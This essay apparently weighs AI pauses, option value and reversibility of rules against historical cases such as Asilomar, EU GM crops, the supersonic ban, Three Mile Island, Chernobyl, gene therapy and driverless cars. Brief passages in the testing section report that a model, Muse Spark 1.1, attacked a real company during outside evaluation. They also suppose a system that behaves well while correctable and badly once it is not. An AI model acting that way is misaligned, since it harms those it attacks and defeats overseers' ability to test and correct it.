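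*Risk Ceilings* assumes that a pause would reduce risk, so these results are not evidence that one would work. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also judged that a strict safety regime would reduce the chance to about 40%. The paper treats that regime as a 12-month pause and chooses *m* to produce the 40%. The model is useful for working out what follows if a pause has that effect. The paper calls its magnitudes judgements. If safety research achieved nothing, limits on computing power that delayed development by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the developer would spend longer running dangerous models.

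Suppose the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10% instead of 75%, with safety research as productive as before. The first month's pause would then lower the chance by about 0.8 percentage points. If a year's delay loses 2% of the future, a month's pause needs to lower the chance by only about 0.15 points to make up for the delay, so it would easily be worthwhile. If safety research were a fifth as productive, the pause would roughly break even. The disagreement about pausing is therefore largely about how productive safety research is, which no one has measured.

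The same number determines whether a government can promise both safety and a short delay. In the scenario, if no safety work is done, the final model is about 57 times as dangerous as the example limit on monthly risk allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With every computer working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months in total. A government that accepts a one-year delay has 30 months available, which is enough. If research is half as productive, the work takes over 34 months, and no policy can keep both promises.

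*Risk Ceilings* describes a plan in which the developer spends a year entirely on safety research and then develops its models along the original path. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the developer can use the rest to improve safety. The plan works if research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. At that level the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers get no service from the developer for 30 months. A company seems unlikely to survive that without public money.

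### Should a pause come early or late?

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) includes a model in which a later pause can be worth more than an early one, because stronger AI systems can make safety research more productive. Amodei reasons similarly when he says researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023.

*Risk Ceilings* tests this idea with a 12-month pause that moves research computing power into safety work. If research stays equally productive throughout, it is best to start the pause immediately, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. Starting immediately is still best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end, because models built during any delay would be unprotected.

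Waiting is better only if early knowledge also goes out of date. If half of it becomes useless by the time the strongest models arrive, and research productivity triples, the best time to start the pause is just after month nine. Starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for pausing immediately. Both assumptions are plausible. For instance, a technique for inspecting today's models might not work on a very different design.

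Still, three points is a small gain for a plan that could go badly wrong. From around month 16 a pause does more harm than good, and a developer that meant to stop at month nine might easily misjudge how far along it was, because it would have no clear sign of which month of the scenario the world was in. Bostrom's argument is a better reason to continue safety research as models improve than to postpone that research.

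### What testing can and can't reveal

Whether a danger shows up in the laboratory depends on what causes it. Gans suggests that laboratory results are reliable when the thing being studied works the same way outside the laboratory. This condition largely holds for drugs and building materials. It holds less well when the outcome depends on how people respond, because a test measures a product's direct effect but not what happens after people adjust to it.

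Testing is therefore best at showing what a model can do. Before release, a tester can find out whether it can discover security flaws, help with a biological weapon or predict illness accurately. For these dangers *q* may well be high, so a developer has good reason to hold a model back until the tests are finished, but little reason to wait much longer. The tests aren't perfectly safe, though. Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company while an outside evaluator was testing it.

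Other harms come from millions of people changing their behaviour. A test can show that a chatbot writes convincing school essays, but not whether students will lose interest in writing or learn more from a tutor that is always available. It also cannot show how employers will reorganise work, or how a new social media algorithm will affect politics after a few years. Pausing release reveals very little about such effects. It makes more sense to release the system to some schools or regions first, measure what happens, and make sure it can be withdrawn.

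Use would reveal a permanent loss of control, but too late for anyone to apply the lesson. Testing may miss it, because a system could behave well while people can correct it and badly once they can't. Smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, give some warning, and people would have fewer to learn from if they had never run capable agents. The absence of failures is much weaker evidence. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, a year without a disaster lowers the chance of one only from 20% to about 19%.

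## Whether early rules can be undone

The argument that caution keeps options open depends on how readily governments lift rules, because finding out that a technology is safe does little good if the law still forbids it. In the two-period example, a one in four chance that a restriction outlasts its purpose is enough to eliminate the advantage of waiting. Governments' record is mixed. The US loosened its rules on genetic engineering within about five years but kept a ban on supersonic flight for more than fifty.

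### The option a regulator holds

Opponents of early rules can appeal to option value too. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) uses what finance calls a real option. A legislature that hasn't yet regulated AI is like a company that has put off building a factory, because it can still act next year. On this view, a law's benefits should outweigh its ordinary costs plus the value of the flexibility legislators give up by passing it.

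Rinehart thinks AI would still be governed while the government waits. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and regulators can also use consumer protection law and product recalls. He admits that companies face legal uncertainty when the government keeps open the option to act later. This may be why Meta supports a federal law on children's apps, since complying with one law is easier than following many state laws and fighting lawsuits. But he would rather leave companies uncertain than have states rush through bad laws.

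A legislature can usually pass a law next year that it declined to pass this year, so Rinehart is right that waiting has value. How much value it has depends on whether the law would be hard to repeal and whether the technology does permanent harm in the meantime. His only claim about existential risk is that detection matters more than prevention. Detection helps if it comes before the disaster and someone has the power to act on it, and companies may not report what they detect unless a law requires it. His argument applies much better to software that ranks job applicants than to a system that might escape human control.

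### Permanent damage and permanent costs

Arrow and Fisher's planner could abandon precaution at any time, at no cost. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, adds that a policy can be irreversible too. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But if the pollution turns out to be harmless, a power company can't recover the money it spent on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait. These effects "work in opposite directions", and ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both.

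In Pindyck's basic model, a pollutant builds up in the environment and a government can end the emissions once and for all, at a cost it can never recover. The yearly damage from each ton of pollutant, *θ*, rises and falls unpredictably. The government learns its current value but never its future one. If damage is as likely to grow as to shrink, the government should act when *θ* reaches

*θ*\* = [*γ* / (*γ* − 1)] × *k* × *ρ* × (*ρ* + *δ*), where *γ* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*ρ*/*σ*²).

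Here *k* is the cost of permanently ending one ton of yearly emissions, *ρ* is the discount rate, *δ* is the share of the pollutant that decays each year, and *σ* measures how much the damage fluctuates. The part in square brackets adds the value of waiting to what is otherwise an ordinary cost-benefit formula.

In Pindyck's example, *k* is $6,667, the discount rate is 4% and 2% of the pollutant decays each year. Under cost-benefit analysis, the government should act once the damage reaches $16 a ton. With *σ* at 20%, *γ* is 2 and the threshold doubles to $32. Suppose the damage is now $20 a ton and emissions are 300,000 tons a year. Acting immediately would cost $2 billion and bring $2.5 billion in benefits, a net gain of $0.5 billion. Keeping the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait. With *σ* at 40%, it should wait until the damage reaches almost $60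 a ton.

Longer-lasting damage justifies acting earlier. If the pollutant never decayed, the threshold for acting would be about $21 instead of $32. That is still about twice what it would be without uncertainty, just under $11. In all of Pindyck's models, more uncertainty means more delay, because adopting the policy commits society to its whole future cost, while waiting another month adds only one month's emissions. He acknowledges that treating every cost of a policy as unrecoverable may be extreme.

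This result applies only partly to AI. Companies adopt office software gradually, so a month's delay in regulating it probably changes little. But a developer can publish a dangerous model in an afternoon, and a rule that arrives a month later may be useless. The cost of safety tests on each model also differs from the cost of cleaning smoke, because a company can stop paying for the tests as soon as the rule ends. It can't, however, recover a year of development lost to a pause.

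Other economists also find that the two effects compete. Pindyck reports a model by Charles Kolstad in which pollution is permanent. If the cost of cutting emissions is fully recoverable, people should pollute less now the faster they expect to learn. If some of it is unrecoverable, uncertainty can raise or lower the amount they should pollute now. According to the economist Charles Sims, the irreversibility of policy often has a larger effect than the irreversibility of environmental damage. He attributes this to political inflexibility as well as sunk costs, so the environmental literature partly supports Rinehart.

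The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. His follow-up, *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), adds that every course of action may bring irreversible losses. Cutting fossil fuel use, for instance, may lead a country to build nuclear plants, which have their own dangers.

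Sunstein also points out that every decision is irreversible in a trivial sense, because a person who spends the afternoon playing tennis can't get it back. So a permanent harm justifies precaution only if it is large compared with what people permanently give up to avoid it. For climate change, he thinks the comparison favours cutting emissions. Someone who wants to restrict AI has to make the same comparison for each restriction.

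### When both the technology and the rule may stick

The two-period example can include both irreversibilities. As before, deploying immediately is worth 6 + 12*s*, where *s* is the chance of withdrawing a harmful technology, and waiting is worth 8 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance that a rule outlasts its purpose. Waiting is therefore better when

4*r* + 6*s* < 1.

| Chance of withdrawing a harmful technology (*s*) | Waiting is better if the chance that the rule sticks (*r*) is below |
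|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 5% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 2.5% |
| 17% or more | Waiting is never better |

With these numbers, a government has little reason to delay a technology that people could probably withdraw. The thresholds depend on the size of the possible harm, which was 60 in the example. If the harm is above 90, deploying a technology that nobody can withdraw has a negative expected value, and even a rule that is certain to stick is better. How likely a rule is to stick therefore matters mainly when the possible harm is moderate.

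A government might also lift a rule too easily. Suppose it always lifts the rule after good news but has a chance *u* of lifting it after bad news too, perhaps under pressure from companies. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12*u*, which is less than the value of deploying immediately if *u* is above one in six. So the option has value only if the government responds to what people learn.

### Recombinant DNA

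In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, or genes for antibiotic resistance, might escape a laboratory and spread. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its danger, but that researchers should still not attempt the riskiest experiments.

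In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. It relaxed them substantially in a revision that took effect in January 1979, and again in the early 1980s, by which time most experiments needed little special precaution. The first major relaxation came about four and a half years after Berg's letter.

Several things made this easier. NIH had issued the guidelines and could revise them itself, and Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none. The guidelines also sorted experiments into containment levels, so NIH could move a type of experiment down a level without abandoning the system. Most importantly, research continued, so scientists could test whether their weakened laboratory bacteria survived in the human gut. The reassuring results gave NIH a reason to relax the guidelines.

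Scientists later disagreed about the episode. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter and thought the rules wasted time and money on an imaginary danger. The rules did cause delays. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene took its work to Porton Down, a British military research site, because the American guidelines required a maximum-security laboratory. But a rival group at the company Genentech built the gene from chemicals instead and succeeded the same year. American patients could get the resulting insulin from 1982. Berg remained proud of Asilomar, and in 2008 he thought scientists had gained the public's trust by pointing out the danger themselves.

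Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for AI, but not a close one. The scientists who asked for the restrictions also had to obey them, so they had the knowledge and the motive to get them relaxed. Almost nobody was making money from recombinant DNA in 1975. An AI company might push just as hard to relax a rule, but officials would have more reason to distrust its evidence because it would have money at stake.

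### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe's rules on genetically modified (GM) crops have been much harder to loosen. Since 1990 a company has needed approval before releasing a GM organism there. New approvals stopped in late 1998, and in June 1999 several governments said they would block any more until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The freeze ended in May 2004, when the EU approved a GM sweetcorn for food. Two years later a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the freeze had caused undue delay.

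The end of the freeze hardly changed European farming. Farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, and they grow most of it in Spain. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban farmers from growing EU-approved GM crops, and more than half have done so.

Companies and universities also ran far fewer field trials in Europe after the late 1990s, and in 2012 the chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. The law was only part of the reason, since many supermarkets and shoppers also refused GM food. Even if the EU had repealed its rules in 2005, farmers might have had few customers for GM crops.

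In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited crops count as GM organisms, which extended the rules to a technique that scarcely existed when legislators wrote them. Some of these crops contain only small changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. In July 2023 the European Commission proposed exempting many of them from the GM rules. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025, with formal adoption to follow in 2026 and the new rules to apply two years later. Plant breeders would then have waited about a decade for relief from the 2018 ruling.

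### Supersonic flight over land

The United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land in 1973, almost three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. The government wanted to protect people on the ground from sonic booms, but it limited speed instead of noise. A much quieter supersonic aircraft would still have been illegal on most American routes, so engineers had little reason to design one.

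The ban was hard to undo because it gave manufacturers little reason to build a quiet aircraft, and without one, regulators couldn't find out how much noise the public would tolerate. NASA eventually paid for an experimental aircraft, the X-59, partly to collect that evidence. It first flew in October 2025. President Trump had already ordered the aviation regulator in June 2025 to repeal the ban within 180 days and write a standard based on noise.

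It is hard to say how much innovation the ban prevented. Concorde burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and only British Airways and Air France bought it, so supersonic travel might have struggled even without the ban. But the ban removed most of the incentive to find out whether it could succeed. NIH's guidelines were much easier to relax because scientists could work under them and show that a precaution was unnecessary.

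### How often early warnings were wrong

If most early warnings prove correct, governments will seldom need to reverse a precaution. The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of a project that began in 2001. The first volume asked whether governments could have acted early enough to prevent the harm from hazards between 1896 and 2000. It drew 12 lessons from 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. In every case, governments had ignored warnings or acted on them too late.

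These histories show that inaction can cause great harm. But the editors chose cases in which the warnings were right, so the collection cannot show how often warnings are wrong. They asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

To fill this gap, the second volume includes Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which is based on an earlier review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They compared each one with the conclusions of international scientific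 bodies or, where there were none, with national reviews and journal articles.

They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence" (at least 67% on their scale) that the risk didn't exist. Their list breaks down as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists still uncertain or divided | 32 | Mobile phones |
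| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without any regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between", and that fear of them shouldn't stop governments from taking warranted precautions. But the 88 cases are examples that critics chose to complain about, most of them from a few books, rather than a random sample of rules or warnings, so we can't treat four out of 88 as the rate at which precaution goes wrong.

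The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the unresolved cases. If we count only the real risks and the false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If half of the 32 unresolved cases proved harmless, the share would be 20 out of 64, or 31%. The definition also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because scientists can rarely be confident that something is harmless.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) praises the idea of the original review but objects that its criteria can label even nonexistent risks "real". For example, the reviewers sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as the true value, or a statistical association as a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently but remain confident that confirmed false alarms are rare.

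GM crops are among the unresolved cases. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Someone who accepts that conclusion might count the European freeze as a false alarm. The freeze probably cost more than a warning label on a sweetener, but a simple count of false alarms would give the two equal weight.

Only two of the four confirmed false alarms were corrected quickly, although Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can correct over-regulation quickly. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return, and the mistake was over after one season. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, and stopped within the year. The other two lasted much longer. The US withdrew permission to irradiate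 canned bacon in 1968 and didn't approve irradiation for spices until 1983. It required a cancer warning on products containing saccharin in 1977 and dropped it in 2000. The irradiation and saccharin measures were standing rules that somebody had to decide to change, whereas the corn and vaccination measures were one-off programmes.

Changing the rules on irradiation didn't lead food companies to use it widely, either. Many people think the main reason is shoppers' reluctance. As with GM crops, a government can lift a restriction more easily than it can dispel the suspicion that grew up around it.

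The swine flu vaccination programme shows that a precaution can do irreversible harm. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths, though some of these people would have fallen ill anyway. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have kept open the choice of whether to vaccinate. The official in charge reportedly thought that distributing it would then take too long, which was a reasonable worry because in 1957 an epidemic had arrived before most of the vaccine reached anyone.

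Hansen and Tickner add that even mistaken precautions can stimulate innovation. They credit the saccharin scare with encouraging companies to develop other sweeteners, and the swine flu programme with leading to a national system for tracking disease. These benefits are real but don't show that the mistakes increased innovation overall, because the same scientists and money could have produced something else.

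### AI rules have moved quickly so far

Governments have loosened AI rules much faster than the histories of GM crops and supersonic flight would suggest. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the Omnibus took effect. It postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

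In the United States, President Biden issued an executive order in 2023 that set safety standards and reporting requirements for AI developers. President Trump revoked it about 15 months later, in January 2025. The US and EU examples are limited evidence against the claim that early AI rules are bound to become permanent. An executive order is easy to revoke because the next president can do it alone. The EU postponed its duties before companies had to comply, so there was no established system to dismantle, and it has not repealed them.

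Neither change followed a discovery that the systems were safe. Biden's order was revoked after a change of president, and the EU acted partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. Both decisions may have been sensible, but they provide little evidence that governments keep or lift rules based on evidence about safety.

### Open weights cannot be recalled

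Some decisions about AI are permanent, such as publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone download, copy and modify the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models come with "no undo button". Users can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model a little further, and sometimes weaken them by accident. A licence offers little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes. The EU's code of practice for developers therefore concentrates on safeguards before release.

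Withholding weights is much easier to reverse, since a developer can publish them at any time. Publication makes *s* zero in the two-period example, so it is the closest thing in AI to flooding Arrow and Fisher's valley. If the danger is large and people could learn about it in the meantime, they have a strong reason to delay publication, even if they would still let the company offer the same model from its own computers.

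But delay has drawbacks here as well. Open models let researchers and small companies do work that they couldn't afford otherwise. Özcan and colleagues cite almost 150,000 open generative AI projects on the programming site GitHub in 2024, nearly twice as many as the year before. A delay also gains only limited time if somebody else publishes a similar model. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task.

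Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a model once there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks, and to give more limited access until then. This keeps open release possible if somebody decides in advance what evidence would be enough. Otherwise a developer could keep asking for more tests, and a temporary restriction would gradually become permanent.

### What makes a rule easier to lift

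Time limits make early rules easier to undo. Kolstad found that temporary cuts in emissions were better than permanent ones, and the shortest-lived false alarms came from programmes with a natural end. An expiry clause like the one in ARI's plan gives a law an end date too, though legislators need to start reviewing the evidence well before then.

Hansen and Tickner recommend building re-evaluation into the original decision. Re-evaluation probably works best when reviewers can relax one requirement at a time, as NIH did. A legislature that can only keep or repeal an entire law may keep a bad requirement for fear of losing the good ones.

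What the rule measures also matters. A limit on noise would have allowed quiet supersonic aircraft as soon as someone could build them. Similarly, a rule based on what an AI model can do in a test would not apply to a harmless model, however much computing power the developer used to train it. But such a rule depends on good tests, and a computing threshold is much easier to check.

Finally, a rule should leave people able to gather the evidence that would justify lifting it. It could exempt research, allow trials with a small number of users, or give independent testers access. A ban on training powerful models would make this difficult, because researchers can't test a model that nobody is allowed to build. They could still study weaker models, but they would have to persuade the government that the results also applied to stronger ones.

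## Whether accidents close technologies down

Governments write many of their strictest rules after something has gone wrong, so anyone who dislikes strict rules has a reason to prevent accidents. This is the trust argument again, and it holds only if a preventable accident delays a technology more than the safety work needed to prevent it.

Suppose the work delays a technology by *c* months and lowers the chance of a serious accident by *d*, and an accident would set the technology back by *T* months. The work then saves time on average if

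*d* × *T* > *c*.

If an accident would delay a technology by ten years, six months of safety work is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 5 percentage points. If the delay would be only one year, the work has to lower the chance by more than 50 points. The argument therefore depends on the delay, *T*, being large. People easily overestimate *T* because they remember the accident and forget what was already going wrong.

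### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The accident injured nobody, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, but companies cancelled or suspended many projects and the nuclear construction industry slumped for two decades. No American utility began building a new reactor between 1977 and 2013.

That gap began two years before the accident. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counted the reactors that American utilities ordered and cancelled each year.

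| Year | Ordered | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Reactor orders collapsed in 1975, and 52 of the 100 cancellations came before 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. The accident may have sped up cancellations a little, since utilities cancelled an average of nine reactors a year from 1974 to 1978 and 12 a year over the next four years.

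Utilities had planned for peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more. Then the 1973 oil embargo raised prices and slowed the economy. By September 1974 utilities had already postponed 70 reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. By 1981 regional forecasts of annual growth in peak demand had fallen to between 1.8% and 4.2%. Utilities cited lower forecasts for about half of the cancelled reactors, trouble raising money for 44 and regulatory changes for 37, often giving more than one reason.

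Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, point out that utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. They accept that the Three Mile Island accident delayed some plants and made them more expensive, but think it mattered less than the other causes combined, which included interest rates of around 20%. France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs, without a similar accident.

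Safety rules may still have done a lot of damage. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites an estimate that labour costs rose by 18.7% a year between 1976 and 1988, and that more than half of labour costs went on professionals such as engineers, supervisors and quality inspectors. Companies hire some of those people to satisfy regulators. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants, unlike coal plants, cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics.

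But the industry had also been hasty. Utilities chose their reactors with very little information about how earlier ones had performed or what they had cost, according to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). Koomey and Hultman report that builders started some reactors with as little as 10% of the design finished.

The clearest delay from Three Mile Island is the ten months during which the regulator issued no operating licences. Some plants lost more time because they had to make changes during construction. The formula should use the ten months rather than the 34 years between the accident and the next construction start.

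### Chernobyl

Chernobyl was far worse. In April 1986 a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned for days, and the wind carried fallout across Europe. Hinderstein (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that "a nuclear accident anytime is a nuclear accident for all time."

In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) tried to measure the effect of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. They compared how fast the number of working reactors grew before and after 1986 in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. Growth fell by an average of 0.301 reactors a year per country, which comes to about 389 fewer reactors over 38 years. In the 15 democracies, the fall was about 0.7 reactors a year. In the other 19 countries, it was close to zero unless the researchers adjusted for income or for each country's earlier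 trend.

They then used satellite data to estimate how much cleaner the air becomes in the nearest city when a nuclear plant starts up. By their figures, each plant saves about 816,000 years of life, so the missing plants would have saved 318 million years. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* concludes from this that the panic killed far more people than the meltdown. Makarin and his co-authors warn against taking the number literally.

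The estimate is probably too high. The study counts reactors when they start working, often about a decade after a utility orders them. American utilities had stopped ordering by 1979, so American growth would have ended around 1990 even without Chernobyl. Yet the paper attributes 141 million of the lost years of life to the United States. The calculation also multiplies the number of reactors by the benefit of a whole plant, and many plants have two or more reactors. If the average were two, the total would halve. Finally, oil prices collapsed in 1986, which made nuclear power less attractive everywhere.

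The paper is more convincing on how an accident helps a technology's competitors. After Chernobyl, American politicians who received more money from fossil fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often, especially when the vote was close. Before the accident, such donations had no clear link to how often politicians voted against it. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions made more speeches against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but didn't speak more about health or clean air in general.

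There is also stronger evidence that the accident itself changed people's minds. Mehic (2020), in *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, found that Swedes in areas with heavier fallout were more likely to vote for the anti-nuclear Green Party, after adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power. Fallout depended largely on where it rained, so the comparison is close to an experiment. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had shut all its reactors by 1990.

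The setback was neither universal nor permanent. Ukraine still gets more than half of its electricity from nuclear power, according to the Kennan Institute. World nuclear capacity kept rising after 1986, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). Isachenkov (2026) reports renewed interest in nuclear power in *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*.

Chernobyl also shows a weakness in the trust argument. Western companies lost business because of a Soviet reactor with serious design flaws. No amount of spending on their own plants would have prevented the explosion, so *d* was zero for them.

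American companies had drawn a similar conclusion about one another after Three Mile Island. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to spread professional safety standards that regulators had not yet codified (Arbel 2026, *Catalytic Regulation*). Its inspectors visit plants and compare them with the best in the industry. American reactors ran at under 60% of their potential output around 1980 and at about 90% by the early 2000s. Better maintenance improves both safety and output, so the institute probably deserves some of the credit, but so does the deregulation of electricity markets in the late 1990s. These improvements did not lead utilities to order new reactors.

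### Gene therapy

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disease, which he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers used a modified cold virus to carry a working gene into his liver. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

Federal investigators found that the researchers had broken their own rules. Gelsinger's ammonia level was too high for him to take part, and the team had not properly reported side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form didn't mention that monkeys had died after large doses of a similar virus. Following the rules would have meant enrolling one fewer patient or accepting a short delay, so *c* was tiny.

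In January 2000 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted the trials at the university's gene therapy institute, and several other institutions suspended their own. The reporting failures extended well beyond Pennsylvania. When the National Institutes of Health asked about trials with the same type of virus, researchers disclosed 691 serious adverse events, of which they had reported only 39 on time.

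The number of new gene therapy trials worldwide fell by roughly a quarter between 1999 and 2003, then recovered to its 1999 level by about 2006. Investors took longer to return, and large drug companies mostly stayed away until the early 2010s. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States approved its first in 2017.

Gelsinger's death was only one reason for the lost decade. Biotechnology shares crashed in 2000 along with the rest of the stock market. From 2002, several children in French and British trials developed leukaemia because the virus used to deliver the gene had inserted it in a dangerous place, and the FDA halted similar trials. The treatments also didn't work very well yet. A government panel had complained in 1995 that researchers were overselling their results. China approved a cancer treatment based on a cold virus in 2003, but it was never widely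 used elsewhere, which suggests that fear was not the only obstacle.

Some of the lost time was productive. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania institute, turned to a gentler type of virus. His laboratory discovered the variant used in Zolgensma, which the FDA approved in 2019 to treat a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants.

By 2025 gene therapy was much harder to stop. Two teenage boys died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, and in July its maker suspended shipments. It resumed them within about a week for patients who could still walk. Many families had seen gene therapies help people, and they wanted access.

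### Driverless cars

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be disabled whenever the computer was driving, and the employee behind the wheel was watching a video on her phone.

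Uber stopped its road tests for nine months after the crash, but the crash probably did not end the programme. In April 2019, a year after the crash, Toyota and two other investors agreed to put $1 billion into the division at a value of $7.25 billion. Uber sold the division to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020, during the pandemic, when its taxi business had shrunk and it was trying to stop losing money.

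Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is a stronger case. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended the company's permits, saying Cruise had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise stopped all its driving, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. The cover-up probably harmed Cruise more than the crash did, since another driver had caused the first collision.

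Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept growing throughout. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, about 50 million of them since March. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes.

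These are the company's own estimates. Quartz (2026) reports that some of the research has been peer-reviewed, but that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. The US traffic death rate is a little over one per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles is too few to compare deaths reliably.

The same figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 crashes that injured someone, whoever was at fault. The company had also issued at least four recalls by the end of 2025, including one because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. It fixed the software and kept operating. Regulators and passengers evidently distinguished Waymo from Cruise, which people who make the trust argument often assume they can't do. It helped that California could suspend one company's permits without affecting another's.

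Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer think the main harm came from caution. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, they blame Congress for failing to pass two bills in 2017 that would have helped driverless cars spread. More than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024, and they believe earlier adoption would have saved many of them. They claim there was already "clear evidence" that the cars were safe. But Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the general public, even in Phoenix, until October 2020, and good safety data came later still. Uber's cars had driven only a few million miles when one killed Herzberg, and a faster rollout in 2018 would have included Uber's cars as well as Waymo's.

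### Aviation

Early flying was very dangerous. More than thirty US airmail pilots died in crashes between 1918 and 1927. Aircraft makers and would-be airlines asked for federal regulation because they thought the public, banks and insurers would not trust them without it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the government to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents.

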